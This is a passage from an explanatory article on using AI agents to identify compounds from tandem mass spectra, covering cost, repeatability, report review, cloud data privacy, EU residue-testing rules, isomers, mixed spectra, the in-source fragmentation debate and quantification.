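Tokens account for $1.11 of the $1.15 cost. Adding MS-GPT made Claude cheaper to run, because without a generator Claude used tokens listing and rejecting structures from memory. Asher and colleagues treat the figures as upper limits because they charged every input token at the full rate. But they also repeated failed runs until every spectrum had an answer, and a laboratory would have to budget for such repeats.

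Whether the agent is worth its extra cost depends on the compounds. For 100 spectra, it costs about $111 more than MS-GPT alone and identifies 23 more correctly, or just under $5 per extra correct answer. Most of those 23 are well-documented compounds. Among the 50 undocumented compounds, the agent gets only four more right, so each extra correct answer costs about $14 if the two groups cost the same to run. Both figures are small compared with the price of having a reference standard made, but the cost adds up over thousands of spectra.

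Asher and colleagues call the agent prohibitively expensive for routine studies of whole samples. They propose using library matching and database search for most spectra, the generator alone for most of the rest, and the agent for the few that matter most. If the first stage dealt with 4,000 of the 5,000 spectra, running MS-GPT on the other 1,000 would cost $40. Sending 50 of those to the agent would add $57.50, for a total under $100 plus the cost of the searches. Choosing the 50 is difficult. A feature that separates patients from healthy people is an obvious candidate, but a spectrum confidently matched to the wrong compound at the first stage would never reach the agent.

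These costs may not apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash with DeepMind's skills. Flash is a lighter model with a different price, and it picks structures from a database instead of judging newly generated ones. The skills also reduce the number of tokens it generates. For example, a run that reads 50,000 tokens and generates 10,000 would cost $0.50 at Opus 5's prices. At a tenth of those prices, it would cost $0.05, or $250 for 5,000 spectra. The real cost could be higher or lower, because the news accounts give only the relative savings in tokens.

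Time and quotas may matter more than price, especially for scientists on Google's free tier. If each run took five minutes, 5,000 consecutive runs would take more than 17 days. DeepMind excluded quota errors from its accuracy figures, according to EconoTimes, but these errors would delay work in a laboratory.

### Getting the same answer twice

A saved batch file should give the same result every time it runs on the same data with the same software, but a language model may not, because it usually generates text partly at random. A different early choice, such as trying a sodium adduct first, can lead to a different list of candidates.

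DeepMind's three attempts per spectrum could have measured repeatability, but the news accounts give only accuracy. If 97% is the average over 300 attempts, nine attempts were wrong. If nine spectra failed once each, a laboratory could correct every error by running the agent three times and taking the majority answer, at three times the cost. But the errors could also come from three spectra that failed every time, in which case the agent would look reliable because it repeated the same wrong answers.

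Databases and models also change between runs. NIST expanded its library in June 2026, so a compound identified at Level 3 in May could match a library spectrum in July and move to Level 2a. This improves the identification, but a laboratory comparing patients it measured before and after June would need to reprocess both groups with the same library. It can keep an old copy of the library for this purpose, but it usually can't keep using a cloud model after the provider withdraws it.

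Asher and colleagues handled part of the problem by using one fixed version of Claude. They also stored each tool result with the tool's version, its inputs and the spectrum, so an identical call returned the stored result. They did this to save money, but a laboratory could use the same records to trace why an answer had changed. K-Dense's *Can an AI Agent Run Your Mass Spec Pipeline?* describes a skill whose 16 scripts all target one version of the mass spectrometry package pyOpenMS. K-Dense, which publishes the skill, tested an agent with and without the skill over 250 runs.

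Particle physicists have tried a stricter arrangement, in which language models write and run the code for individual tasks while Snakemake, an ordinary workflow program, controls the order (*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, 2025). The models still differed in reliability, so fixing the order doesn't remove all the variation.

For large batches, it seems better to use the agent before the run than during it. The agent could draft a patRoon script, a chemist could check it once, and the laboratory could run it unchanged on all 5,000 spectra. The script couldn't adapt to unusual spectra, but the laboratory could pass those to the agent.

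### Reviewing a convincing report

An agent's report can be wrong even if every number in it is right. For example, a report might name paraxanthine in a urine sample and cite the fragment at m/z 124.0505, formed by the loss of CH3NCO, with a mass error of 1 ppm. That evidence supports theophylline equally well, but a reviewer who checks only the cited peak will approve the report. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check which other candidates would produce the same peak, so the report should list the next-best candidates and any strong peaks its answer doesn't explain.

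Asher and colleagues instructed Claude to name the peak, neutral loss or tool result behind any change to its first ranking. If the spectrum couldn't separate the candidates, Claude had to say so and keep the order it had received, since changing it would be "guessing dressed as analysis". The software also recorded every tool call, so a reviewer can check that a quoted result came from the tool. A script can check the formulas and mass errors, leaving the chemist to judge the chemistry.

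Review could use up much of the time the agent saves. Reviewing 5,000 reports at three minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. If 97% were correct, the reviewer would be looking for 150 wrong reports among 4,850 correct ones, and it is hard to stay alert when errors are so rare. A laboratory could measure how alert its reviewers are by mixing in reports it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. It could also limit full review to the compounds that affect a study's conclusions and label the rest as unreviewed.

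### Sending data to a cloud service

Removing the sample's name doesn't make a spectrum anonymous. If a drug company uploads the spectrum of an unpublished compound, anyone with access to the data could work out the compound's formula and perhaps part of its structure. A chemist who mentions in the prompt which drug a patient takes could also be sending health data, which EU law protects if someone could identify the patient.

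Some older software, including GNPS2, the online mzCloud search and CSI:FingerID, also sends spectra to outside servers, though MZmine and MetFrag can run on a laboratory's own computer. An agent sends data to the model's provider as well, and one with web access may also send masses or candidate structures to other sites. Before using Mass Spec Skills, companies should check how long Google may keep the data, whether it may train models on them, and which outside services the skills contact.

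Restricting the agent helps somewhat, but the model and tools in Asher and colleagues' closed set-up still ran on remote servers, so a laboratory that copied it would send its spectra outside. For secret compounds, running the model and databases on the laboratory's own machines is safer, but the laboratory would have to test how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

### Identification rules in residue testing

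Some laboratories must also meet legal criteria. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808 sets the criteria for official drug-residue tests on food-producing animals and on products such as meat, milk and honey. To confirm a substance by mass spectrometry, the laboratory must collect at least four identification points for an authorised drug and five for a banned or unauthorised one.

| Evidence, in agreement with a standard | Points |
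|---|---|
| Separation by chromatography | 1 |
| A precursor ion measured at high resolution | 1.5 |
| A fragment ion measured at high resolution | 2.5 |
| Total | 5 |

Each piece of evidence must also fall within fixed limits. In liquid chromatography, the retention time must be within 1% of the standard's. The relative intensities of the ions must be within 40% of the standard's, and high-resolution masses must be accurate to 5 ppm, or to 0.001 for ions below m/z 200.

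For example, a laboratory might test honey for chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that the EU bans in food-producing animals. If the chloramphenicol standard leaves the column at 5.00 minutes, the signal in the honey sample must appear between 4.95 and 5.05 minutes. If one of the standard's fragments is half as intense as another, the ratio of the same two fragments in the sample must be between 0.30 and 0.70. A signal at 5.10 minutes fails even if its fragments match perfectly.

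An agent can't earn these points by reasoning about a spectrum, because each one depends on measuring a standard. It could still flag an unexpected signal and suggest what it might be, but the laboratory would then have to obtain the standard and validate a method for that substance. The final checks compare pairs of numbers, which ordinary software does reliably. Official laboratories also need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to validate software changes before use. A cloud model that changes without notice would therefore be hard to use for confirming a result.

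## Identification tasks that Mass Spec Skills leaves unaddressed

A program that starts from a fragment spectrum can't recover information that the spectrum doesn't contain. Established software already does other tasks that DeepMind may not have built into its tool. Brunck and colleagues describe Mass Spec Skills as a way to interpret tandem mass spectra "at scale". In the news accounts, the work begins with an unlabelled spectrum and ends with a proposed structure. These accounts mention the problem of close isomers but don't cover finding features, separating mixed spectra or measuring amounts. The tool may be able to do these tasks, but the accounts give no reason to assume so.

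### Isomers with the same fragments

Mirror-image molecules have the same bonds with the same strengths, and the gas they collide with has no handedness, so they break into the same pieces in the same proportions. The antidepressant citalopram is an equal mixture of two mirror-image forms, and escitalopram is only one of them. Their spectra are identical, so no program can determine from the fragments which drug a patient took.

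Fragment formulas distinguish only some isomers that differ in the position of a group. Theobromine and theophylline both appear at m/z 181.0720, but one fragment separates them. Theophylline and paraxanthine produce fragments with the same formula, so a program can compare only the heights of the peaks, which also change with collision energy.

For such cases DeepMind recommends retention time, ion mobility or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), according to both IT之家 and EconoTimes. In their ordinary forms, none of these separates mirror images either:

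| Measurement | What it depends on | Theophylline and paraxanthine | Mirror images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention time, ordinary column | How strongly the molecule clings to the coating | Separable with a suitable column and solvent | Same time |
| Retention time, column with a one-handed coating | How well the molecule fits the coating | Separable with a suitable coating | Often separable |
| Ion mobility | The ion's size and shape | Difficult, since they are nearly the same size | Same result in an ordinary gas |
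| NMR | The surroundings of each atom | Clearly different | Same signals, unless the chemist adds a one-handed reagent |

In ion mobility, an electric field pulls ions through a gas such as helium or nitrogen. Compact ions hit fewer gas molecules and arrive sooner than spread-out ions of the same mass and charge. The travel time gives the collision cross-section, roughly the area that the ion presents to the gas. In *Illuminating the Dark Multi-Omes*, Patti (2025) presents combining ion mobility with mass spectrometry as a way to study the uncharacterised part of biological samples.

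A longer path separates similar ions better. PNNL describes a device called SLIM that folds a 42-foot track into a box the size of a laptop. Adam Hollerbach's team at PNNL connected it to a high-resolution mass spectrometer and measured peptides and lipids. Ions left the track faster than the spectrometer could process them, so the team added gates that discard some.

A laboratory without a reference standard can still use these measurements by predicting their values for each candidate. Suppose 200 isomers fit a spectrum and their predicted retention times are spread evenly over ten minutes. If the predictions are accurate to within one minute either way, about 40 candidates fall within the two-minute window around the measured time. Suppose also that the predicted cross-sections of those 40 are spread evenly between 142 and 158 square ångströms, and that these predictions are accurate to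 within 3%. If the measured cross-section is 150, the window is nine square ångströms wide and about 22 candidates remain. Ion mobility removes a smaller share of the candidates because isomers tend to be similar in size.

These invented numbers show why prediction shortens the list of candidates without identifying the compound. Theophylline and paraxanthine would probably both stay on the list, since a prediction with a one-minute error can't separate compounds that leave the column seconds apart. Measured reference values are much more precise, but someone must first have measured every candidate. With cross-sections known to within 0.5%, the window would shrink to 1.5 units and leave about four of the 40.

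NMR can distinguish theophylline from paraxanthine directly. Paraxanthine has a methyl group beside the only hydrogen on its smaller ring, and NMR can detect that the two are close together. In theophylline, both methyl groups are on the larger ring, too far from that hydrogen. But NMR usually needs micrograms of purified compound, thousands of times more than a mass spectrometer needs, which rules it out for much biological work. *Plant single-cell metabolomics and metabolite imaging* notes that a single cell yields so little of each compound that identification is difficult even by mass spectrometry.

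Mass Spec Skills may also fail to use retention time to rank candidates, although a chemist often has it already because the spectrum came from a chromatography run. The news accounts mention retention time only as an extra measurement for difficult cases. An agent could in principle run a retention-time predictor as easily as it runs a fragmentation program.

### Finding features and grouping adducts

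Before anyone can choose a spectrum to identify, software such as MZmine or MS-DIAL has to find the features and group those that belong together. Chi and colleagues processed 61 public datasets of human plasma and serum and found a median of about 50,000 features in the Orbitrap datasets. Only a quarter to a third of the features had a strong signal and a clean peak shape.

They then grouped the features with their program khipu, which looks for known mass differences between signals that leave the column together. For caffeine, it could link four signals:

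| Signal | m/z | Difference from the protonated ion |
|---|---|---|
| Protonated caffeine | 195.0877 | none |
| The same with one carbon-13 atom | 196.0911 | 1.0034 |
| Caffeine with sodium | 217.0696 | 21.9819 |
| Caffeine with potassium | 233.0436 | 37.9559 |

All four correspond to a neutral mass of 194.0804, so the chemist searches the database once, with the correct mass. A typical dataset contained 5,000 to 6,000 such groups, covering about 16,000 features. Khipu could explain about 80% of the most intense features but far fewer of the weak ones, probably because their carbon-13 peaks and minor adducts fall below the detection limit.

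A list of mass differences that suits one laboratory may not suit another. *Characterization of Electrospray Ionization Complexity in Untargeted Metabolomic Studies* surveys 142 datasets to find out whether standard lists could work for particular instruments, sample types or chromatography methods.

An agent given a single spectrum has none of this information. It can't check whether an ion at m/z 217.0696 is sodiated caffeine without the stronger signal at m/z 195.0877, which the instrument recorded but the input omits. The easiest remedy is to run khipu or MZmine first and tell the agent which adduct they found. If the instrument never fragmented a feature, the laboratory has to run the sample again with the instrument set to select that ion.

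### Spectra that mix several compounds

The instrument selects every ion in a narrow range around the precursor's m/z, often about one unit wide. If two compounds in that range leave the column at the same time, their fragments end up in the same spectrum, called a chimeric spectrum. *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome* lists such spectra among the reasons that software fails to assign structures.

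Theobromine and theophylline could produce one, because no selection range can separate two ions of identical mass. Suppose theobromine leaves the column slightly earlier, and the instrument could fragment the mixture every two seconds:

| Fragment | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138.0662 (theobromine) | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 110.0713 (theobromine) | 5 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
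| 124.0505 (theophylline) | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| 96.0556 (theophylline) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 5 |

A spectrum taken at four seconds contains peaks from two isomers, but it seems to come from one compound that can lose either piece equally well. Cleaning the spectrum doesn't help because both isomers' peaks are equally strong. An agent that assumes a single compound may rank a third isomer above the two that are present.

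The full table shows which fragments come from the same compound, because those fragments rise and fall together. MS-DIAL uses this pattern to separate mixed spectra. But in data-dependent acquisition, the usual method, the instrument fragments an ion once and then skips it for a while, so it records only one column of the table. One column doesn't show the pattern, so the laboratory has to improve the chromatography or change the acquisition method.

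Data-independent acquisition (DIA) covers the full mass range by fragmenting everything in one wide window, for example 25 m/z units, then moving to the next window and repeating the cycle. As a result, nearly every spectrum contains fragments from more than one compound. Caffeine and theobromine would fall in the same window, and both produce a fragment at m/z 138.0662, so software has to work out how much of that peak came from each. MS-DIAL does this for small molecules, and DIAMetAlyzer can also estimate how many of the resulting annotations are wrong.

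IT之家 and EconoTimes don't mention data-independent acquisition (DIA) in their coverage of Mass Spec Skills. A laboratory could still separate its DIA data with MS-DIAL and pass each reconstructed spectrum to Mass Spec Skills. Any separation errors would carry over into those spectra, and the 97% result doesn't measure how well the agent handles them.

### The dispute over in-source fragmentation

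Some ions break before the instrument selects ions to fragment, either in the electrospray source or on the way into the spectrometer. The pieces then appear as separate features, and the instrument may select and fragment them like any other ion. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, can lose phosphate groups this way and become ADP and AMP, which are also metabolites. A library search on the spectrum of the AMP formed this way could return an excellent match even if the sample contained no AMP. The clue is that the false AMP has exactly the same retention time as ATP.

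Giera, Aisporna and colleagues (2024), in *The hidden impact of in-source fragmentation in metabolic and chemical mass spectrometry*, argued that in-source fragmentation explains much of metabolomics' dark matter. They examined METLIN library spectra of 931,000 pure compounds, recorded at zero collision energy, where ideally no compound should break. About 70% of the ions were fragments. They also pointed out that humans have only about 20,000 genes, some of which code for enzymes, and that instruments detect far more features than those enzymes seem able to account for.

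The main published reply is *Discovery of metabolites prevails amid in-source fragmentation*, by El Abiead, Rutz and colleagues (2025). They reprocessed public data on about 30,000 pure compounds and found a median of zero to two fragments per compound, depending on how the molecule was charged. The typical fragment was 1% as intense as the intact ion. For molecules with two or more hydroxyl groups, which break easily, the median was 5%. At those intensities, fragments of most compounds would be too weak to detect in a real sample. They also objected that the METLIN data aren't public, so nobody else can check the 70% figure.

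Chi and colleagues estimated in-source fragmentation in blood, which avoided the question of which standards to trust. They listed the most common mass differences between co-eluting signals and counted the features that fragmentation could explain. They also looked for known MoNA fragments at the same retention time as their parent ions. By both methods, in-source fragments made up less than 10% of features. They argue that stronger signals in a real sample mask weak fragments that would be detectable in a pure standard.

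In Strachan (2025), in *The Dark Metabolome Debate Continues*, Gary Siuzdak and Martin Giera, two of the original paper's four authors, defend the 70% figure. It counts only fragments at least 5% as intense as the reference peak, Siuzdak says, and the settings that gave their critics a lower number also make the instrument much less sensitive. But they accept that the share is lower in biological samples and cite 10% in plasma and 34% in another experiment. Their opponent Pieter Dorrestein gives a range of 2–36% in Strachan (2025), in *The Dark Metabolome*. The two sides are therefore close on the numbers for real samples:

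| Source | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Giera and colleagues | 931,000 pure compounds | About 70% of ions are fragments |
| El Abiead and colleagues | About 30,000 pure compounds | Median of 0–2 fragments per compound |
| Chi and colleagues | 61 sets of human plasma or serum | Under 10% of features |
| Dorrestein's summary of other studies | Biological samples | 2–36% of signals |

The 70% figure is a poor guide to blood or soil samples, and it doesn't measure how many compounds remain unidentified. El Abiead and colleagues tried to count these in a human faecal reference material by merging signals that seemed to come from the same molecule. Only 260 of the resulting 1,485 groups had an annotation, leaving 82% without one. Chi and colleagues likewise found that only about 30% of their groups matched the mass of any compound in the Human Metabolome Database.

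Giera replies that an unnamed molecule isn't necessarily a metabolite, since it could be a contaminant or come from a person's diet or surroundings. This is a fair objection to claims about undiscovered biology, but it matters less for identification software, because a laboratory that finds an unnamed contaminant still has to identify it.

Dorrestein says that reviewers cited the dispute when they rejected grant applications and papers by younger researchers looking for new metabolites. The *Perspective*, which El Abiead and Dorrestein also worked on, reports finding no published case where in-source fragments led to a wrong biological conclusion. This is weak reassurance, because such a search would miss any mistake that nobody had noticed.

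A newer argument concerns molecules that react in the spray instead of breaking. LCGC International's *ASMS 2026* (2026) reports a study by Song and colleagues in which a mixture of 70 known metabolites produced 1,744 ions, about 25 per metabolite. Some came from oxidation or reactions with the solvents, including methanol, which can add a methyl group. When they added such reactions to their software, the share of annotated signals in one dataset rose from about 9% to more than 50%.

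If methanol methylated theobromine inside the instrument, the product could be caffeine. An agent could then identify the ion correctly but wrongly conclude that the sample contained caffeine. Retention time would help reveal the error, because caffeine formed in the instrument would share theobromine's retention time, whereas caffeine from the sample leaves an ordinary column later. A chemist could also switch to methanol containing heavy hydrogen, which would shift the false signal by about three mass units and leave real caffeine's signal unchanged.

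The rise to 50% needs more testing before anyone applies it widely. A longer list of permitted reactions will explain more signals by chance, so the result depends on how many decoy reactions would have fitted equally well. LCGC International also wrote its account after an interview with Siuzdak, who has argued for years that many unexplained signals are artefacts. But the finding raises a problem for Chi and colleagues' count, because they tested only the 20 most common mass differences for each type of ion, and some of their 5,000 to 6,000 groups could be products of rarer reactions.

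A single spectrum doesn't show whether its precursor ion came from the intact molecule or was a fragment formed in the ion source. Khipu and MZmine can flag a suspicious feature because they also use data on the other ions that eluted at the same time. *In-Source Fragmentation Searches in NIST26 Chromatogram Window* (Little, 2026) covers how to search for such fragments with NIST's software. The accounts of Mass Spec Skills don't mention a similar check, so a laboratory should do one before it submits a spectrum.

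### Gas chromatography, lipids, peptides and glycans

IT之家's account refers throughout to small molecules and tandem mass spectra. It mentions hormones and nutrients, some of which are lipids, so the tool may handle some lipids. It doesn't mention gas chromatography, peptides or glycans (chains of sugars). Each has established software of its own:

| Data or molecules | What the usual measurement can't show | Software in use |
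|---|---|---|
| Electron-ionisation spectra | The mass of the intact molecule, if all of it breaks | NIST's library and search program; AMDIS for overlapping compounds |
| Lipids | The positions of double bonds | MS-DIAL; LipidBlast, a library of computed spectra |
| Peptides | Leucine versus isoleucine | MaxQuant, MSFragger |
| Glycans | Which sugars are present and how they join | GlycoWorkbench |

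**Electron ionisation**, used with gas chromatography, knocks an electron out of each vaporised molecule with an electron beam. This usually breaks many of the molecules immediately, and no precursor is selected first. Caffeine keeps its intact ion at m/z 194.0798, but some other compounds lose theirs completely, which leaves the formula step with no mass to start from. Software that expects an added proton would also subtract the proton's mass and search for a molecule slightly lighter than caffeine.

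Libraries work much better for electron-ionisation spectra than for tandem spectra. NIST's 2023 collections contain 394,000 electron-ionisation spectra of 347,000 compounds, and 2.4 million tandem spectra of only 51,000 compounds (Neumann et al., 2025). Nearly all laboratories use the same electron energy for electron ionisation, so about one spectrum per compound is enough, compared with 47 in the tandem library. An agent would have less to add for electron-ionisation data because a plain library search covers nearly seven times as many compounds.

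Siuzdak's group reported in 2017 that the heat can break down small molecules before the instrument measures them. Chemists often attach trimethylsilyl groups to make a compound vaporise more easily, and each group adds 72.0395 Da to the mass. Software then identifies the altered compound, and someone has to work back to the original.

**Lipids.** A common membrane lipid has a phosphocholine head, a 16-carbon tail and an 18-carbon tail with one double bond. Its protonated ion is at m/z 760.5851, and its main fragment, at 184.0733, comes from the head. Every lipid with that head produces the same fragment, so the spectrum shows the class and the total length of the tails but little about each tail. A second spectrum, of negative ions, shows the tails separately at m/z 255.2330 and 281.2486, but an agent would have to know to request it.

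Even then, the double bond could be in several places along the tail. Ordinary collisions rarely break the tail at the double bond, so this is a limit of the measurement. Laboratories that need the position treat the lipid with ozone, which cuts the tail at the double bond, or use another fragmentation method.

**Peptides.** Peptides are chains of amino acids, and programs such as MaxQuant compare their spectra with sequences predicted from an organism's genes. PubChem is unsuitable for identifying most of them. Leucine and isoleucine have the same formula and each add 113.0841 to a chain's mass, so ordinary fragments can't distinguish them. A gene sequence usually can, but a search of chemical structures would miss that information. *In-source fragmentation in mass spectrometry-based proteomics* describes how peptides can also break before the measurement and look like shorter ones that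 were never in the sample.

**Glycans.** Glucose, galactose and mannose are isomers, so each adds the same 162.0528 Da to a chain. Two glucose units can join in 11 ways, including maltose, cellobiose and trehalose, all with the formula C12H22O11. Longer chains can also branch. Fragments help determine the order of the units, but specialists often need ion mobility, or enzymes that cut only one kind of link, to work out the rest of the structure.

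DeepMind tested Mass Spec Skills only on small make-to-order molecules, so the published accuracy doesn't apply to lipids or short peptides, even if the tool accepts them.

### Confirming the structure and measuring the amount

To confirm an identification, an analyst first compares the retention time and fragments of a reference standard with those of the unknown. The analyst can then add some of the standard to the sample as a further check. If the existing peak only grows, the two compounds probably match, but if a second peak or a shoulder appears, they don't.

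This check works only if the chromatography separates the candidate compounds. If the column doesn't separate theophylline from paraxanthine, either standard would seem to confirm either compound, so the chemist should run both. For a molecule that nobody has described before, El Abiead and colleagues call for independent evidence from NMR, X-ray crystallography, chemical synthesis or circular dichroism, which measures how a compound absorbs left- and right-handed light. No software can replace these steps, though an agent could suggest which standards to buy first.

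Hollerbach sums up chemists' questions about a sample as "What is this, and how much is there?" Mass Spec Skills addresses the first question, and neither news account mentions measuring amounts. Peak size alone can't give the amount, because some molecules pick up a charge far more easily than others. Two compounds with equal peaks may differ tenfold or more in concentration. Salts and fats in the sample can also suppress the signal.

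Chemists usually solve this by adding a known amount of the same compound labelled with heavy isotopes. Theobromine with six heavy hydrogen atoms appears at m/z 187.1097, where the instrument can measure it separately from ordinary theobromine. Suppose a chemist adds the labelled compound to a concentration of 2.0 micromoles per litre, and its peak area is 400,000, while that of ordinary theobromine is 600,000. The ratio is 1.5, so the sample contains about 3.0 micromoles of ordinary theobromine per litre. If fats in the sample halve both signals, the ratio stays the same.

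Programs such as Skyline, which is free, and the instrument makers' own packages do this arithmetic and fit calibration curves. The range of concentrations is a harder problem. El Abiead says the concentrations of chemicals in blood span about ten orders of magnitude, more than an instrument can cover in one run. Laboratories therefore often dilute a sample to measure its abundant compounds and use a separate, more sensitive method for the rare ones.

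Misidentifying a compound also makes its measured amount wrong. The body turns caffeine into paraxanthine, so a patient who takes theophylline for asthma and drinks coffee has both paraxanthine and theophylline in their blood. If the column doesn't separate them, the laboratory measures their sum and reports too much theophylline, and a doctor might then lower a dose that was already correct.
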